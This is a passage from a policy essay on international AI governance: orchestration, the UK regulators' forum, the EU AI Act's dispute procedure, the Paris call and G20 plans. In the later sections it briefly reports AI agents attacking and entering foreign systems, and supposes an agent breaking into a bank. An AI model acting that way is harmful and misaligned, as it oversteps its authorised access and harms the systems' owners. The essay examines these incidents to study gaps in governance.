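Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, scholars of international regulation, give the central body a larger role. They describe "orchestration", in which an organisation with little power of its own enlists willing intermediaries and supports them with money, expertise or public approval. The intermediaries then influence the companies or governments whose behaviour the organisation wants to change. The UN Environment Programme cannot order a company to do anything, but it helped launch the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards thousands of companies now use to report on their environmental effects. Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way when it coordinates the international testing network and pays outside researchers. If an intermediary stops following the orchestrator's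 aims, the orchestrator can only withdraw its support.

Orchestration therefore depends on finding intermediaries that want the same result. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) say in *Global AI governance* that this may be difficult in AI. They point out that companies have the least to gain from strict protections, so industry-led groups and technical standards bodies may not be good places to write them. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from Partnership on AI in 2020 after concluding that it had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

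In 2015 Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, proposed a more modest body, a governance coordinating committee for each emerging technology. It would have a small staff and no power to regulate. It would track what public and private bodies were doing, point out overlaps and gaps, and bring together the people who could fix them. This suits problems that no one is responsible for. If a respected committee publishes a list of gaps and names the agency best placed to fill each one, that agency will find it more embarrassing to wait. But the agency could still ignore the list, and the committee would need donors who accept that the list might name them too.

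Roberts and colleagues want to strengthen existing international bodies. They give two reasons why a powerful new institution is unlikely to succeed. Governments see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, so they distrust each other's intentions. The older international institutions also have overlapping mandates, far more members than they used to and a poor record of reform. A new AI body would have to overcome the distrust and could add to the overlap. Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement a weak regime complex, because the bodies in it have some links but mostly work apart. They would prefer these bodies to agree on common targets, share more information and set up ways of resolving conflicts.

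They think a body of experts should supply the common goals. A UN body would be the most legitimate choice, but they doubt one is achievable, so they suggest the OECD as a stopgap for questions about AI's economic and social effects. Countries outside the OECD might ignore its advice. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, could make that less likely by asking the OECD to carry out particular projects, as it has done on international tax.

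The tax example shows that expert staff with the G20's backing can produce a detailed agreement but can't make a powerful country follow it. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and that June the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts. An AI agreement could face the same problem, because the United States is the country most likely to want an exemption and is home to most of the leading developers.

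Roberts and colleagues also rely on the history of climate policy. After the Copenhagen talks failed in 2009, governments put less faith in one central agreement and encouraged cities, companies and individual countries to act. They believe AI policy should do the same without first spending decades on failed central negotiations. They admit that some participants broke their promises. Global carbon emissions were also higher in 2024 than in 2009, so the new approach is easier to defend as realistic than as sufficient. For AI, the proposal seems strongest on subjects where slow improvement is acceptable, such as common definitions and national skills. It offers little for emergencies, such as when somebody has to stop a model from spreading within a week.

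### Who decides when regulators disagree

Four British regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum without anyone in charge. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom set it up in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. They plan work together and share research. In a trial that began in April 2024, they also gave companies a single answer to questions that concerned more than one of them. The Forum has no legal powers, and each member keeps its own duties.

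Google's plan to block third-party cookies in its Chrome browser tested this arrangement. These cookies are small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Blocking them promised more privacy, a matter for the Information Commissioner, but might also have given Google's own advertising service an advantage over its rivals, a matter for the CMA. In May 2021 the two regulators published a joint statement on how competition and privacy fit together. The CMA then used its own powers to accept binding commitments from Google, and consulted the Information Commissioner about privacy. The cooperation worked because the regulators could find a solution that suited both. If they had wanted opposite things, neither could have overruled the other, and Google might have had to ask a court to decide.

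In December 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed giving the Forum a basis in law and an independent chair, but the government did not adopt the idea. The Forum also does not include the medicines and equality regulators, so it would not bring together everyone responsible for a model that both a hospital and a recruitment agency use.

The EU's AI Act names somebody to settle disputes. Each member state has its own authorities for most uses of AI, and an AI Board with one representative per country helps them to apply the law in the same way. The Board gives advice, but the European Commission makes the final decision. For example, the Italian authority might order a recruitment tool off the Italian market because it breaks the Act. The procedure then runs as follows:

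1. Italy tells the Commission and the other member states what it has done and why.
2. They normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the order as justified, and the other countries must act against the tool too.
3. If anyone objects, the Commission consults Italy and the company and decides, normally within six months of Italy's notice.
4. If the Commission supports Italy, every member state must act. If it doesn't, Italy has to withdraw the order.

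For practices the Act bans, the two deadlines are 30 and 60 days. Italy's order can apply in Italy while the others argue, so the system has some ability to respond to an emergency.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, so 27 countries do not have to agree about each one. In the proposal that led to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, the Commission sought to centralise more of the supervision. It wanted the AI Office alone to supervise most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as chatbots, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would still supervise a hospital tool that a different company had built on the same model. Having one office supervise the whole product removes a common source of disputes, but it also means that lobbyists have fewer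 people to persuade.

| Arrangement | Members | Who decides when members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (UK) | Four regulators | Nobody in the Forum; each regulator applies its own law, and courts settle legal disputes |
| EU rules for most AI products | National authorities of 27 countries | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| International testing network | Nine countries and the EU | Nobody; following the guidance is voluntary |
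| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states, with companies and other groups taking part | Nobody |
| Paris call | Governments, companies and civil society groups that signed | Nobody |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Nobody; leaders normally act by consensus |

The EU can settle disputes because its members have already accepted the authority of the Commission and a common court. No international AI forum has similar authority over its members.

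### Agreements between governments

Governments designed the UN Global Dialogue for discussion. It covers only non-military AI and meets for up to two days a year, next in New York in 2027, and its chairs write a summary. A country with no AI developers of its own may have few other occasions to raise a neglected problem with governments that could solve it, but the Dialogue cannot assign the problem to any of them. The United States is unlikely to let it acquire that power. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

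The Paris call of 9 November 2026 contains more specific promises, some of them from companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models and create ways to shut them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Everyone agreed to strengthen early warnings and to study whether they need a special mechanism for international cooperation.

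Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The text published by the Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) relays a Canadian list with the leaders of six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. Britain appears only on the Dutch list. The call remained open to new signatures, which could explain why the Dutch list has more governments, but not why it has one fewer company. Seven companies took part in the meeting, and some reports give that number.

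The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta matters more than the exact number of signatories. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting, but his government did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

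He may be too pessimistic about the public repository of test results, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has contributed to it. A promise to build a shutdown mechanism is harder to check. It also doesn't settle who may order a company to use the mechanism, which is the most important question in an emergency. Under the Paris call, each company decides for itself whether to use it.

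The United States and China have direct influence over far more of the leading developers. Their governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. It could be valuable if an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese bank. The Chinese government would need to know quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, and the US government could make the company stop.

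Past experience with such channels is not very encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. An AI channel that depends on good relations could fail in the same way. An AI channel would probably be more reliable if technical staff used it regularly for small incidents, so that answering a call did not look like a political concession.

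Britain has the most ambitious timetable. It takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, and Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press. The UK government's account of the Paris meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), puts AI at the top of the G20 agenda and mentions work on international standards.

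The G20 has no permanent staff and cannot enforce what its leaders sign. It usually needs consensus, so the United States and China each have a good chance of weakening the text. The other members can go ahead without one of them, as they did in November 2025, when they issued a declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite a US boycott. But an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to cover.

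A narrow agreement would therefore be more useful than a broad one that lets everyone carry on as before. Each G20 government could promise that its own office for AI incident reports would pass on any warning about a system in another member country. That would make these offices responsible for the problem that the Medicare breach exposed, and no country would have to accept another's decisions about its companies. The G20 could then ask the OECD to write a common reporting form, as Roberts and colleagues would probably recommend.

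### Whether the patchwork is organising itself

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to choose between a central body and many separate ones. They proposed watching the existing bodies to see how far their rules and principles conflict, whether they coordinate to complement each other's work, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps before anyone forces them to, which the researchers call "catalyst". They suggested surveying experts, mapping the links between organisations and using software to look for contradictions in their documents.

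**Conflict.** The sharpest clashes of 2026 came from national decisions about access. The June order to Anthropic cut off foreign users, and in the autumn the White House briefly kept new models from the British institute. International texts are mostly consistent with each other, but that may only be because they are vague. Roberts and colleagues note that every G20 member endorsed fairness in AI, yet the EU moved to ban uses of facial recognition that China permits, including systems that recognise ethnicity. There are too few binding international rules to tell whether the bodies' rules conflict. This will be easier to judge if Britain gets its agreement and the institution that Finland and Norway want is created.

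The evidence is best for coordination, and it is fairly good for technical work. The main examples are the testing network's joint exercises and guidance. In June, G7 leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models.

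Joint meetings and documents are only indirect evidence of coordination. Stronger evidence would be an institute relying on another's test instead of running its own, or a regulator acting on a foreign institute's finding. There is little public sign that either has happened.

Cihon and colleagues named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that could outperform people at every task as subjects that international law did not clearly cover. Six years later, neither has a treaty. This delay counts against the idea that separate bodies will deal with hard problems on their own, although the main obstacle may be that powerful countries don't want such treaties. Cihon and colleagues also warn that the problem may be geopolitical, in which case a central body would only add another layer to the dispute.

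It is too early to judge whether the gaps that appeared in 2026 will be filled. The attacks by OpenAI's agents showed that developers had no general duty to warn the foreign owners of systems their agents entered. By early December the Paris signatories had promised better warnings, and Australia was preparing a law. The Pentagon's research agency acted within weeks of the Morris worm, but it could use its own money and needed no new legislation. A few months is a short time for governments to agree on a legal duty.

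Nobody seems to have taken on the monitoring. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the board of UN agency heads could review the results regularly. A committee of the kind Marchant and Wallach proposed could also do it, and might find it easier to criticise the OECD and the UN. Whoever does it should decide beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise, any government that dislikes the conclusion can ask for more time. The Manchester summit in November 2027 is a natural deadline. If developers still have no duty by then to warn the foreign victims of their agents, it will be hard to maintain that the existing bodies are filling the gaps by themselves.
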